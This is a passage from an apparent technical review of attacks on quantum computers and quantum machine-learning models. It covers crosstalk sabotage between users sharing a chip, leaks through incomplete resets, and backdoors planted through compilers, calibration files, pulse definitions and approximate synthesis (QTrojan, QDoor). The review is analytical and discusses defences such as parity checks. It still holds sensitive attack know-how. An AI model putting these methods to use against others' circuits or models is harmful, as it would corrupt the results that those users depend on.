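These differences affect which gates an attacker should use. On a superconducting chip, the usual attack repeats one CNOT, with its target qubit next to the victim. The target flips back and forth while the control stays in 1. In an ion trap, any two ions can interact, and gates on either attacking ion might disturb the victim. In *Crosstalk Attack Resilient RNS Quantum Addition*, Gaur and Thapliyal (2024) therefore designed three gate sequences that keep both attacking qubits changing. One swaps the control and target at each step, and the other two change phases instead of bits.

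### Attacks on search and arithmetic circuits

Ash-Saki, Alam and Ghosh published the first study of the CNOT attack in 2020. One circuit they attacked was a three-qubit version of Grover's search, an algorithm that makes a marked answer appear much more often than the others. According to Gicev and colleagues, about 30 CNOTs on adjacent qubits made the right answers no more common than the wrong ones. *Crosstalk Attacks and Defence in a Shared Quantum Computing Environment* (Harper, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2024) showed the same kind of failure on a real five-qubit IBM machine.

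The attack's damage depends heavily on which qubits it uses. *Enabling Multi-programming Mechanism for Quantum Computing in the NISQ Era* (2021) measured pairs of simultaneous CNOTs on a 27-qubit IBM machine. Some pairs didn't affect each other, but in the worst case a CNOT's error rate rose more than fivefold. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance that ten CNOTs all run without error falls from 90% to 60%. Harper and colleagues found similar variation in simulations fitted to the 27-qubit ibm_hanoi. Attacks from further away did less harm on average, but some victims directly beside the attacker were nearly unaffected.

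More attack gates don't always do more harm. According to Gicev and colleagues, Mehra and Kalev found that the damage to Grover's search rose and fell as they added CNOT gates. They also found that it depended on the attacking qubits' starting state. The rise and fall could happen if each gate turns a victim's qubit slightly further in the same direction, because enough small turns bring it back to where it started.

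An attacker may not need to know which qubits are vulnerable. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Switching for Secure Multi-programming of Near-Term Quantum Computers*, ran as many CNOTs in parallel as possible, hoping that some would disturb the victim. They assumed that the provider leaves a gap between users and avoids simultaneous CNOTs on closely spaced pairs. On IBM Hanoi, CNOTs five steps away still reduced the fidelity of a test circuit by up to 18%. Fidelity here measures how closely the circuit's output matches a noiseless simulation.

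Kumar and colleagues also report that fidelity fell for 58.7% of the 682 combinations they tested, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because random variation alone would make it fall for about half. Their attack on the Bernstein–Vazirani algorithm, which finds a hidden string of bits, is more convincing. On the 127-qubit IBM Osaka, it hid the right answer for four of ten strings. They then disguised the attack as an ordinary optimisation circuit and ran it against 16 victims on IBM Hanoi. Eight gave unreadable answers even when running alone, and the attack changed the answers of five of the other eight.

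Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *SWAP Attack* that a single CNOT gate can disturb another user's circuit. They placed the gate's two qubits far apart on the 127-qubit ibm_brisbane, so the compiler had to connect them with a chain of SWAP gates. The share of right answers from another user's two-qubit Grover search was between 18% and 77% when the chain crossed its qubits, compared with between 88% and 94% when the search was moved off the chain's path.

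Their lowest result is below the 25% that random guessing would give. Relaxation would explain this, because it turns 1s into 0s and the right answer was 11. That would also suggest the damage came from extra gates and waiting on the victim's own qubits, not only from crosstalk at a distance. A provider could prevent this damage by keeping each user's SWAPs within that user's region of the chip.

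The SWAP attack also depends on favourable conditions. Lee and colleagues fixed the compiler's random choices so that the path stayed the same, and tried to run all the experiments before the machine's next calibration. To find good positions, they measured the victim's accuracy directly, which a real attacker couldn't do without a copy of the victim's circuit. They also failed to reproduce earlier crosstalk attacks on ibm_brisbane. The German government study likewise found that crosstalk attacks worked on older chips but not on modern ones, although the success on IBM Osaka shows that some chips of the same size were vulnerable.

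For ion traps, Gaur and Thapliyal tested their sequences on adder circuits, using an emulator of a commercial 20-qubit machine. Their best sequence did more harm to an adder with an eight-qubit output than repeated CNOTs did, which reduced the share of right answers from 61.6% to 46%. They suggest that changes in entanglement between the attacking qubits make their sequence stronger, but the entanglement values they give are around 10⁻¹⁵, which is zero apart from rounding error. An emulator's results also depend on how accurately it models crosstalk.

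Machines that move their ions between separate zones have a further weakness. Moving an ion heats it, which makes later gates less accurate, and cooling it takes time. An attacker could submit a circuit whose gates keep pairing ions from different zones, forcing the machine to move them repeatedly. Saki, Topaloglu and Ghosh proposed this attack in *Shuttle-Exploiting Attacks and Their Defenses in Trapped-Ion Quantum Computers* (2021). The heat harms a victim only if the attacker's and victim's ions share a zone or travel together, but the delays could affect everyone whose circuit is waiting for the same operations to finish.

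The table compares results for each attack that has a measured or simulated outcome. Percentages are shares of shots.

| Attack | Machine | Victim | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated CNOTs nearby | Real IBM machine, 5 qubits | Three-qubit Grover search | Right answer in most shots | All answers about equally common |
| Many parallel CNOTs at a distance | Real IBM Osaka, 127 qubits | Nine-qubit Bernstein–Vazirani circuit | Right answer most common, at 14% | A wrong answer most common, at 10% |
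| One CNOT with a chain of SWAPs | Real ibm_brisbane, 127 qubits | Two-qubit Grover search | 88–94% right, with the chain elsewhere | 18–77% right, with the chain crossing the victim |
| Alternating phase changes | Emulated ion trap, 20 qubits | Adder with eight-qubit output | 61.6% right | 35.6% right |

### Attacks on learning models

Results for search and arithmetic circuits are only indirect evidence about learning models. Grover's search fails when the right answer no longer stands out, which can happen under noise that would only shrink a simple classifier's scores. Crosstalk that rotates a qubit is more dangerous for a classifier because it can reverse the sign of the score.

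Ash-Saki, Alam and Ghosh attacked a quantum classifier. Gicev and colleagues report that CNOTs on several pairs of qubits reduced the classifier's accuracy more than CNOTs on any one pair, but they don't give the size of the drop.

Among the circuits Kumar and colleagues attacked on IBM hardware was an eight-qubit neural network with 192 CNOTs. The attack lowered its fidelity by more than 12% compared with running alone, which was their criterion for success, even though unused qubits separated the two users. The attack failed when the victim's circuit ran on qubits chosen by a different method. They also attacked a group of three larger circuits, including a 16-qubit neural network, and lowered fidelity by 21.4% on average. They compared output distributions and didn't measure how many inputs the networks misclassified.

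Crosstalk can also interfere with training. Kumar and colleagues ran an eight-qubit optimisation circuit on IBM Hanoi and recorded how its score changed with two adjustable angles. With an attacker on the same chip, the score varied less as the angles changed, so the gradients were smaller. If an attack halves a gradient, the owner needs about four times as many shots to measure it with the same relative precision. An optimiser trains a QNN in the same way, although the circuit tested wasn't a classifier.

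In *Pulse-to-Circuit Characterization of Stealthy Crosstalk Attack on Multi-Tenant Superconducting Quantum Hardware*, Shubha and Farheen (2025) tested two classifiers in simulation. They modelled three qubits in a line with no decoherence. The attacker controlled the shape and strength of the pulses on the first two qubits, and the victim used the third.

The first victim was a one-qubit QNN that sorted flowers from the Iris dataset, a standard small test set, into two classes. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 50%, no better than guessing, when the attack came before its gates, but barely changed when the attack came after them. The second victim was a classifier that checked whether two input bits differed. Its output probabilities changed by only about 0.01, whether the attack came before or after its gates.

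The QNN result needs independent confirmation. Shubha and Farheen say the attack corrupts the calculation of the model's weights, but in their design an ordinary computer calculates those weights from ordinary data. The attack can only affect predictions, by changing the qubit's state before the model rotates it. The training method should also push most scores close to +1 or −1, so the small rotation they describe shouldn't change many answers. The simulation must have included a stronger effect than that, and it's unclear whether a real chip would behave the same way.

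Pulse attacks have also worked on hardware. Gicev and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues used custom pulses on IBM and Rigetti machines and significantly changed the victim's results in all four of their scenarios. The main obstacle for an attacker is getting pulse-level access, because a service that accepts only standard gates doesn't let users choose a pulse's shape or frequency, although they can still repeat CNOTs.

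### Can the previous user leave a trap?

Users who take turns on a machine still share its qubits. Each circuit is supposed to start with every qubit in 0. Qubits decay to 0 if left alone, but this is slow. Kumar and colleagues give 250 µs as IBM's default delay between shots. At the median T1 of ibm_pittsburgh, a qubit left in 1 would still be in 1 after that delay 42% of the time. Machines can reset qubits faster by measuring them and applying an X gate to any that read 1, but errors in the measurement or the gate leave some qubits in the wrong state.

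If the one-qubit classifier's qubit starts in state 1 with probability r, the classifier's score becomes (1−2r)⟨Z⟩. At r = 0.42, the score shrinks to about a sixth of its value but keeps its sign. Above r = 0.5, every prediction reverses.

However, the previous user's leftover state mainly affects the next user's first shot, because later shots start from the state left by the model's previous shot. One wrong shot out of 2,952 changes the average by less than 0.001. An imperfect reset could seriously reduce the model's accuracy if the provider alternated between users from shot to shot, but otherwise it is more useful to an attacker for learning what the previous user did.

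The evidence that Gicev and colleagues review concerns leaks from one user to the next through incomplete resets. Mi and colleagues found that, on seven-qubit IBM machines, results could depend on the previous user's state even after 31 resets. Repeating the reset a random number of times leaked less than a full system reset and was 300 times faster.

An attacker can also exploit the higher energy levels of a superconducting qubit. The states 0 and 1 are the two lowest levels, and suitable pulses can push the qubit above them. An ordinary reset may then fail, because its X pulse is tuned to the transition between 0 and 1. The next user's gates would also have little effect on the qubit until it decayed. *What is Quantum Computer Security?* (2025) cites a 2023 conference paper on defending resets against this attack.

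A qubit in a state above 1 could spoil several shots, but probably not a whole job, since higher states usually decay faster than state 1. The attacker would also normally need pulse control, because IBM's standard gates work between states 0 and 1 and reach higher states only through errors.

### Do strangers share a chip today?

The crosstalk attacks require multi-tenancy. Gicev and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that providers still control when circuits run and generally don't offer full multi-tenant access. *Quantum Software Security Challenges within Shared Quantum Computing Environments* (2025) likewise describes sabotage through crosstalk as a risk if providers run several programs at once.

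Kumar and colleagues say that QuEra, which builds quantum computers from uncharged atoms, already supports a limited form of sharing. They cite an Amazon example of parallel tasks on QuEra's Aquila machine, but those tasks could all come from one customer, so the example doesn't show that different customers can run circuits beside each other. If they could, atoms in neighbouring programs might interact. In one simulation that Gicev and colleagues describe, such interactions reduced fidelity to about 0.875.

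Providers have a reason to start letting users share a chip. Kumar and colleagues note that the 27-qubit IBM Prague could reliably run circuits on only about nine qubits, which left two thirds of the chip idle. Running two programs at once would double the number of jobs it could finish.

An attacker sharing the computer couldn't choose a particular victim as long as the provider decided which programs ran together. Kumar and colleagues consider a queue in which an attacker submits one program in five and 40% of attacks succeed. A victim's program would then have an 8% chance of being spoiled. Submitting that many programs could be expensive and easy to notice.

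Without multi-tenancy, another user can affect a model only through what the previous job leaves on the qubits. A model's owner can still cause crosstalk by running several models in parallel on one chip. A dishonest provider or compiler can also run CNOTs on the idle qubits beside a model. Because these gates don't act on the model's own qubits, the model would pass a check of its function, but an owner who inspected the full compiled circuit could see any gates the compiler had added.

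## What can a dishonest compiler do to a model?

A compiler decides which gates the machine runs, so a dishonest one can change the function a model computes. Assigning bad qubits or inserting needless SWAPs only adds noise, which mostly affects inputs already close to the boundary between classes. Adding a rotation can move even distant inputs across that boundary. This is riskier for the attacker, because comparing the circuit before and after compilation could expose the change.

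### Cancelling the input with a rotation

The one-qubit classifier encodes its input with RY(x), applies the trained RY(θ) and outputs the score cos(x + θ). If training has set θ to 20°, an input of 50° gets a score of cos 70° ≈ 0.34, which is class A, and an input of 100° gets a score of cos 120° = −0.5, which is class B.

To produce class B for the first input, a dishonest compiler can insert RY(−50°) after the encoding, which cancels the encoding rotation and returns the qubit to |0⟩. The compiler then adds RY(130°), which encodes an input of its own choosing, and the score becomes cos 150° ≈ −0.87. Consecutive rotations about the same axis merge, so the compiled circuit need not contain extra gates, only a different value for one RZ angle.

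The cancelling rotation depends on x, but the compiler can read x from the circuit, because every new input produces a new circuit with x among its angles. It could therefore also alter only the circuits whose encoded values match a pattern, such as one particular image. Apart from noise, the backdoored model would have the same clean accuracy as the original, and the attack success rate would be 100%.

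### QTrojan

An attacker who can't see the input needs gates that cancel every x. Chu, Jiang and colleagues, in *QTrojan*, found such gates for angle encoding. On one qubit, the attack works as follows:

1. RX(π/2) turns the qubit from the north pole of the sphere to a point on the y axis.
2. The encoding RY(x) turns the sphere about the y axis, so the qubit stays where it is, whatever x is.
3. RX(3π/2) completes a full turn about the x axis and brings the qubit back to |0⟩.
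4. RY(φ) writes the attacker's value in place of x.

The trained rotation then gives cos(φ + θ), so with θ = 20° and φ = 130°, inputs of 50° and 100° both score −0.87. Attacking a larger model takes the same three extra gates on each qubit.

The compiler in this attack is honest. The victim downloads a circuit design that the attacker has already fitted with the extra gates, and trains it on private data. Before each compilation, the victim also downloads a configuration file with the machine's latest calibration, which the compiler uses to turn the circuit into pulses. The attacker adds a few lines to this file that set the extra gates' angles to π/2, 3π/2 and φ. Without those lines, the gates do nothing. The lines can pass for ordinary pulse calibration, and the altered encoding's pulses last exactly as long as the original's.

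Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor, because training adjusts only the gates after the encoding. The attacker needs a value of φ that the trained model will put in the target class, but doesn't need the training data. In the one-qubit example, any φ between 70° and 250° works. An attacker who doesn't know θ could use a value typical of the target class, but would need some idea of what the inputs look like.

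Chu and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated 16-qubit classifier of MNIST digits, with noise modelled on that of an IBM machine. They compared it with a conventional backdoor that the attacker plants by poisoning the training data.

| Task | Accuracy without a backdoor | Poisoned data: CDA | Poisoned data: ASR | QTrojan: CDA | QTrojan: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 98.25% | 91.56% | 99.5% | 98.25% | 100% |
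| Four digits | 58.6% | 43% | 68.75% | 58.6% | 100% |

The perfect scores follow almost directly from the design. The model is identical to the clean model when the trigger is off. Turning the trigger on makes every image the same input, which gets the same answer, so the success rate should be close to either 100% or zero, depending on φ. The owner would also see every input assigned to one class while the trigger was on, so an attacker would do best to use it briefly.

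Chu and colleagues also tested a reduced version of the attack, adding only the first gate, RX(π/2), to between one and four of the 16 qubits. In the two-digit task, altering one qubit gave a 100% success rate. In the four-digit task, the rate rose from 61% with one qubit to 73%, 81% and 100% with two, three and four. Even with four altered, the other twelve qubits still carried their part of the image, so the model must have relied heavily on a few qubits. Without the final RY gate, however, the attacker has no angle to set and may be unable to choose which class the disturbed model outputs.

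### Where QTrojan fails

QTrojan can't target specific inputs. Whoever controls the configuration file decides when the attack runs, but the model gives the same answer for every input compiled with that file.

*Quantum Trojan Insertion* (2025) describes a more selective design for quantum circuits in general. It notes that basic Trojans are easy to detect and that compiler optimisation can remove them. Its own Trojan uses controlled gates, which act only when other qubits are in a particular state, so it stays dormant until the input meets a set condition. In an angle-encoded model, this trigger would be imprecise. A qubit that encodes an input of 60° is in state 1 with probability sin² 30° = 25%, so a gate controlled by that qubit would partly act even if the input wasn't meant to trigger it. A compiler that reads x from the circuit avoids this problem.

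The attack also depends on angle encoding, because it needs a point on the sphere that RY(x) never moves. Amplitude encoding prepares its state with many rotations and two-qubit gates that vary from input to input, so in general no starting state is left unchanged by all of them. *QDoor*, which proposes a rival backdoor, tested QTrojan on an amplitude-encoded classifier of two kinds of iris. QTrojan pushed some inputs from each class into the other but couldn't force a chosen class.

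QTrojan's gates would only partly block the input under dense angle encoding, a variant that writes two numbers into each qubit, commonly with an RY rotation followed by an RZ. The gates would cancel the first number, but they would turn the RZ into a rotation about the y axis, so the second number would still reach the model. Chu and colleagues nevertheless report a successful attack on a four-qubit model that used this encoding and was trained to predict a sine curve. With the trigger on, the model predicted a flat line. They again used two RX gates and one RY gate on each qubit, but they give the angles only for ordinary angle encoding, so the attack on the sine model may have used different ones.

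Nowmi and colleagues adapted QTrojan to their own nine-qubit simulated model and tested it on harder tasks, with all ten MNIST digits and with 23 classes of Android malware. They found that the attack failed with this many classes, which they interpret as a limit on its scalability.

The number of classes may not be the whole explanation. A fixed input gives a fixed answer however many classes there are, although it is harder to find an angle that gives the right class out of 23. Re-uploading may also be a cause, since their angle-encoded model appears to encode the input again in every layer. Gates around the first encoding can't hide the later copies. Putting the same gates around each copy wouldn't help, because the trick only works if the qubit starts in |0⟩, which it usually doesn't after the first layer. If re-uploading is the cause, owners could use it as a low-overhead defence against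 this attack, but it wouldn't stop a compiler that reads x and changes every copy.

### Injecting gates during transpilation

A compiler can also harm a model by inserting gates unrelated to the encoding. Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal (2025), in *Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks*, inserted gates into a two-class QNN, and the most damaging insertion reduced its accuracy by 23%. Some of their Trojans add noise by exploiting the fact that every quantum gate has an inverse. A gate followed by its inverse would add noise without changing the circuit's function.

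Others use the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Inserted just before measurement, it changes the one-qubit classifier's score from cos(x + θ) to sin(x + θ). An input that scored almost 1 now scores almost 0, so the classifier is close to guessing on what were its highest-confidence inputs.

The German government's SecQML study also tested attacks on transpilation. Fraunhofer IKS describes a backdoor in the transpilation process, which is a particular risk when a third party runs it. It reports that injecting gates this way was a powerful attack on several types of model, but that common error-detection methods such as parity checks were effective against it. The summary gives no accuracies or detection rates, so these findings are hard to compare with other results. BSI has since started a follow-up project with further practical experiments.

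A parity check tests whether the number of 1s among a group of qubits is even or odd. The owner could add this check to the one-qubit classifier by putting a second qubit in |0⟩ and applying a CNOT after the trained rotation. The state becomes α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, so the two readings should always agree. If the compiler then inserts RY(φ) on one of the qubits, they disagree with probability sin²(φ/2). An inserted X gate would make them disagree in every shot, and a 20° rotation in about 3% of shots. Over 2,952 shots, readout errors on ibm_pittsburgh would cause about 25 disagreements, and the 20° rotation would add about 90.

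This check misses anything that happens before the CNOT. QTrojan's gates change the input first, so both qubits would give the same wrong answer. The check would also miss an X gate on each qubit, because the two flips leave the parity even. The dishonest compiler also compiles the check, so it can place its gates where the check will miss them. Parity checks are therefore more useful against an attacker who inserts gates at random, or whose gates were fixed before the owner added the check.

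### When a gate's label doesn't match its pulse

An attacker can hide a change from someone reading the compiled circuit by making it in the pulses, one level below the gates. Some software lets users define custom gates, each with a name, a list of qubits, and the pulses that carry it out. In *Jailbreaking Quantum Computers*, Xu and Szefer (2024) examined two such packages, Qiskit and Amazon Braket's Python software, and concluded that both were vulnerable to attacks in which the pulses don't match the gate's description.

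In their main scenario, the attacker alters the pulse definitions in the victim's program, for example through a public code repository or a compromised compiler. The gate-level circuit looks the same. A gate labeled as acting on qubits 0 and 1 could play its pulses on qubits 2 and 3 instead. Or a custom gate could contain two X pulses that cancel each other on the classifier's qubit. If the attacker sends one to an unused qubit, the classifier's qubit flips and a score of 0.34 becomes −0.34.

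The attacker can also change the pulses. A pulse at the wrong frequency barely affects its qubit, and a pulse with half the amplitude rotates the qubit about half as far. Phase is the most useful property for attacking a trained model, because virtual Z rotations encode the trained angles as phase shifts between pulses. Adding δ to the shift inside RY(θ) turns it into RY(θ + δ), and the score becomes cos(x + θ + δ). At δ = 180°, every prediction reverses. The pulses keep their shape and length, and the circuit takes no longer to run. Xu and Szefer also describe an attack on pulse timing, but note that later versions of Qiskit and IBM's machines blocked it.

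These changes are hard to spot because correct pulses also vary. They differ from qubit to qubit, and providers recalibrate them every day or even every few hours, so a user can't compare them with a stored copy. A user who could translate each pulse back into a rotation would still need to know what the rotation should be. In Grover's search, the rotations follow from the algorithm, but a neural network's trained angles have no meaning that a person could check.

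An owner who recorded the trained angles could compare them with the recovered ones. But some researchers train the pulses directly, without gates, so the only record is the pulse data.

Xu and Szefer carried out their attacks against quantum teleportation (a way of transferring a qubit's state) and Grover's search on the 127-qubit ibm_osaka, but tested the attack against the neural network only in simulation. The hardware results show that the mismatch occurs on a real machine. How well the attack works against a trained model on a noisy machine has not been tested.

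In 2024, they listed IBM's Qiskit, Amazon Braket and PennyLane, a software package for quantum machine learning, among the platforms that exposed pulses to users. IBM withdrew pulse-level control from its machines in early 2025, so its customers can no longer submit altered pulses. This also blocks QTrojan's original method on those machines, because that attack relies on the victim's own computer producing the pulses from a configuration file, and IBM now produces them from the gates users submit. A false calibration file could still steer the compiler towards bad qubits, but setting the angles of the hidden gates would require tampering with the compiler or with IBM's own control software. The change doesn't protect customers from a dishonest provider, whose software still turns every gate into pulses where customers can't see it.

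### The access each attack needs

*Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* groups backdoors by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. Attacks on training data typically need to poison 5% to 10% of the examples. Attacks on compilation often need no data, but the attacker must be able to change something after the model is finished and before it runs on the machine. The table compares the attacks in this section on that basis.

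| Attack | What the attacker must control | What was shown |
|---|---|---|
| QTrojan | The circuit design before training, and the configuration file at each compilation | All inputs forced into one class, in simulation with two and four classes |
| QuPT (Bhowmik and colleagues) | Gates in the circuit | A 23% loss of accuracy in a two-class QNN |
| SecQML's gate injection | The transpilation step | Strong effects on several types of model; parity checks worked against it |
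| Mismatched pulses | Pulse definitions in the victim's program | Attacks on teleportation and Grover's search on ibm_osaka; attack on a QNN in simulation |

The survey puts QDoor in the same group, but a QDoor attacker must also influence the model's training, because the compiler only has to work as normal.

The published labels for these attacks are inconsistent. The survey's table lists QTrojan as always on, although the survey's text and the original paper describe a backdoor that the configuration file switches on. Nowmi and colleagues class QTrojan as a white-box attack, although the attacker that Chu and colleagues describe never sees the training data or training details. Nowmi and colleagues class QuPT as black-box, even though its attacker has to insert gates somewhere in the software.

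Where an attacker can make changes matters more than how much the attacker knows about the model. QTrojan's attacker has to get a design adopted and later corrupt a file that the user trusts. The operator of a compilation service can skip both steps because customers send it their finished circuits with the inputs included.

The survey points out that inspecting a model before compilation can't reveal gates that a compiler adds afterwards. QTrojan is a partial exception, because its dormant gates are already in the design the user downloads. Chu and colleagues expect users to overlook them, since automated searches now produce many circuit designs that people can't easily interpret. So far, the evidence for all these attacks comes from demonstrations in which researchers planted the gates or pulses themselves.

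## Can an honest compiler activate a hidden backdoor?

An honest compiler can activate a hidden backdoor if the user lets it approximate. Some compilers reduce the number of gates by returning a circuit that computes almost the same function as the original. A model's supplier can train the model so that this small difference switches on a backdoor. The model can then pass the customer's tests as downloaded but misbehave once compiled, even though nobody has tampered with the compiler. *QDoor* introduced this attack in 2023 and reports success rates of up to 100%. However, the attack needs a much looser compiler setting than the usual default, and the experiments probably ran on simulated machines.

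### How approximate synthesis works

Ordinary compilation translates a circuit gate by gate. Synthesis instead starts from the circuit's unitary, the matrix that describes what the circuit does to every state, and builds a new circuit to match it. Approximate synthesis allows a small mismatch if that reduces the number of two-qubit gates, which are the noisiest.

A loosely compiled circuit can be more accurate than a nearly exact one because it uses fewer gates. In one example from *QDoor*, an eight-qubit classifier needed 32 CNOTs when compiled almost exactly and 16 when compiled loosely, and the shorter circuit was more accurate on both test machines. At the 1.8% CNOT error rate that the paper cites, halving the number of CNOTs raises the chance that they all run without error from 56% to 75%.

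The compiler works in three steps:

1. It partitions the circuit into blocks. The matrix for a whole circuit quickly becomes too large to handle. *Robust and Resource-Efficient Quantum Circuit Approximation* (2021) notes that comparing two 20-qubit circuits once takes 2⁴⁰ inner products, about a trillion. BQSKit, the open-source compiler used for QDoor, limits blocks to three qubits by default. As *Circuit Partitioning Using Large Language Models for Quantum Compilation and Simulations* (2025) explains, its default partitioner goes through the gates in order. It adds each gate to an open block that shares a qubit with it and has room, or else starts a new block.
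2. It searches for a replacement for each block. The search in BQSKit starts with a minimal circuit and adds one layer of gates at a time, tuning the angles numerically after each addition. It returns the first circuit whose error is below the user's budget.
3. It puts the new blocks back together.

BQSKit defines the distance between two circuits with matrices U and V as

d(U, V) = √(1 − |Tr(U†V)|²/N²),

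where N = 2ⁿ for n qubits and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is 0 when the circuits do the same thing, apart from an overall phase that no measurement can detect, and it is never more than 1. *QDoor* instead writes the condition as Tr(U†V) ≤ ε, where ε is the error budget. That can't be meant literally, because two identical eight-qubit circuits have a trace of 256, so a perfect copy would fail.

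The budget applies to each block, and the errors can add up. *Multi-Qubit Dyadic Phase Fixing for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Compilation* (2026) notes that the total distance is at most the sum of the blocks' distances. Ten blocks with a budget of 0.01 each could therefore put the compiled circuit up to 0.1 away from the original.

### A gate that the compiler deletes

A controlled rotation turns one qubit by an angle δ only if another qubit is in state 1. It normally takes two CNOTs. The distance between this gate and no gate is √(1 − cos⁴(δ/4)), so a compiler allowed an error of up to 0.1 by this measure can delete the gate if δ is 16° or less.

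An attacker could use this to hide a backdoor in the one-qubit classifier. The attacker adds a second qubit that is in state 1 when the input carries the trigger and in state 0 otherwise. If the trained gates turn the first qubit by 98° for some triggered input, the score is −0.14, which is class B. The attacker then adds a controlled rotation of −16°, which brings the total to 82° and the score to +0.14, the correct class A. The customer tests the model and sees nothing wrong. When the compiler deletes the controlled rotation to save two CNOTs, the triggered input moves back to class B. Inputs without the trigger keep their scores because the deleted gate never acted on them.

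At a budget of 0.01, the compiler can only delete controlled rotations of up to 1.6°. The same trick would then move the score from +0.014 to −0.014, and both values are smaller in magnitude than the standard error of 0.018 for 2,952 shots. Larger circuits allow bigger changes for some states, because the distance is an average over all possible states. If two eight-qubit circuits are 0.01 apart, ⟨Z⟩ changes by at most about 0.02 on average, but for a few states the change can reach 0.23. The attacker still has to train the model to keep triggered inputs close to the boundary between classes, unless the errors of several blocks add up. The tables in *QDoor* list prediction counts but not how close the predictions were to the boundary.

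### Training a model to change when compiled

In QDoor, the attacker designs and trains a model and uploads it to a public repository. Call the downloaded model f and a compiled version f̂. Training minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where x is an input and y its correct label. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The first term therefore trains the downloaded model to do its job. M is the malicious term, and λ sets its weight.

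The sums cover every compiled circuit that ties for the fewest two-qubit gates at each of several error budgets. The attacker has to include all the tied circuits because the customer's compiler could return any of them, and looser budgets produce more ties.

The malicious term depends on the attacker's goal:

- For general failure, M = [α − L(f̂(x), y)]², with α = 5. A cross-entropy of 5 means that the compiled model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.7%.
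- For failure on one class, the attacker uses the same term with α = 4, but applies it only to inputs from that class.
- For a triggered backdoor, M = αL(f(xₜ), y) + βL(f̂(xₜ), yₜ), with α = 0.5 and β = 1. Here xₜ is an input with the trigger and yₜ is the attacker's class. The first part trains the downloaded model to ignore the trigger, and the second trains the compiled model to obey it.

None of the backdoor terms trains the compiled model to classify clean inputs correctly, so the attack relies on the compiler to preserve that behaviour. The equations also don't specify how the optimiser gets its gradients, which matters because a tiny change in the angles can make the compiler return a different circuit.

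### What the tests found

*QDoor* tested the attack on classifiers for two kinds of iris, two or four MNIST digits, and two or four types of clothing from FashionMNIST, a similar set of small images. The iris model used two qubits and amplitude encoding. The image models used eight qubits and angle encoding, with each image reduced to eight numbers. The attacker poisoned 8% of the data, and the trigger occupied one qubit. The table shows the results for the triggered backdoor with an error budget of 0.01 on two IBM machines, Melbourne and the noisier Cambridge.

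| Task | CDA before synthesis | ASR before synthesis | CDA, Melbourne | ASR, Melbourne | CDA, Cambridge | ASR, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 100% | 0% | 94.3% | 100% | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, two classes | 96.4% | 0% | 96.1% | 100% | 94.7% | 92.6% |
| FashionMNIST, two classes | 82.5% | 0% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 82.1% | 93% |
| MNIST, four classes | 64.4% | 0% | 57.4% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
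| FashionMNIST, four classes | 63.8% | 0% | 58.2% | 78.6% | 47.9% | 81.1% |

The attack was much less reliable with four classes, though those models were also poor classifiers before compilation.

The other two goals produced large drops in accuracy. When the goal was general failure, the two-digit model's accuracy fell from 96.7% before synthesis to 0.8% on Melbourne. An owner would notice that at once, and could recover the right answers by swapping the two labels. The attack on one class is harder to notice in a model with many classes. In the four-digit task, accuracy on the chosen digit fell from 62.1% to 2.1%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 61.5% to 55.3%.

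The 0% success rates before synthesis are surprisingly low. The four-digit model misclassified more than a third of its clean inputs, so it should have assigned some triggered inputs to the attacker's class by accident. Training the downloaded model to classify triggered inputs correctly may explain this. If so, an otherwise mediocre model is unusually accurate on triggered inputs, which could reveal the backdoor to someone who found the trigger.

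*QDoor* also concludes from the 0% rates that existing detectors would miss the backdoor in the downloaded model. One such detector found an older kind of backdoor within five minutes. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no comparable detection time or score for QDoor's models.

Some of the reported clean accuracies are inconsistent. For the two-digit task on Cambridge with a budget of 0.01, the paper reports 56.3% accuracy for a model without a backdoor in one table and 83.6% in another. The backdoored model in the table above scored 94.7%. A backdoor shouldn't improve a model by that much, so the results probably vary a lot between training runs or compiled circuits.

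The trigger is also large. It takes up one qubit, which carries an eighth of the reduced image in the eight-qubit model and is half of the two-qubit iris model. An attacker who can only mark the original picture would need a mark that survives the reduction to eight numbers. *HarmQ* argues that this reduction dilutes or removes the small patches that work as triggers in classical networks.

### The 13-fold improvement

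*QDoor* claims to improve ASR 13-fold and CDA by 65% on average over a backdoor that the attacker plants by poisoning the training data, as in a classical network. The gains in the paper's table are much smaller. Across its 20 combinations of task, machine and error budget, ASR averages 81% for QDoor and 35% for the older backdoor, a 2.3-fold improvement. CDA averages 73% for QDoor and 56% for the older backdoor, a 31% improvement.

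Averaging the ratios instead of the rates can produce a much larger figure, because the older backdoor sometimes had almost no success. In the four-digit task on Cambridge with a budget of 0.001, QDoor's ASR was 45.8%, 229 times the older backdoor's 0.2%. In three other combinations the older backdoor never succeeded, so the ratio is undefined. In the two-digit task on Melbourne with a budget of 0.01, both attacks reached 100%.

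The older backdoor's results are also inconsistent. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, it reaches an ASR of 61.8% in an eight-qubit circuit on Cambridge with a budget of 0.01, but its best eight-qubit result under those conditions in the main table is 30.8%. The survey *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* mistakenly lists the 65% improvement as a clean accuracy of 65%.

### Which compiler settings activate it

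The attacker needs to know the compiler's search algorithm, the machine's native gates and the customer's error budget. *QDoor* argues that the first two are easy to guess, because leading synthesis tools share an algorithm and most machines have similar gates. The attacker can allow for an unknown budget by training on several values around 0.01, which gave the best average accuracy for FashionMNIST on Melbourne.

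The guess doesn't have to be exact. On Melbourne, a model trained for a budget of 0.01 kept its ASR within 5% for budgets from 0.001 to 0.1. On Cambridge, only budgets of 0.01 and 0.1 activated the backdoor reliably. The Melbourne range can't apply to every task, though, because in the main results for that device, reducing the budget from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered the ASR from 68.6% to 49.5% on the four-digit task.

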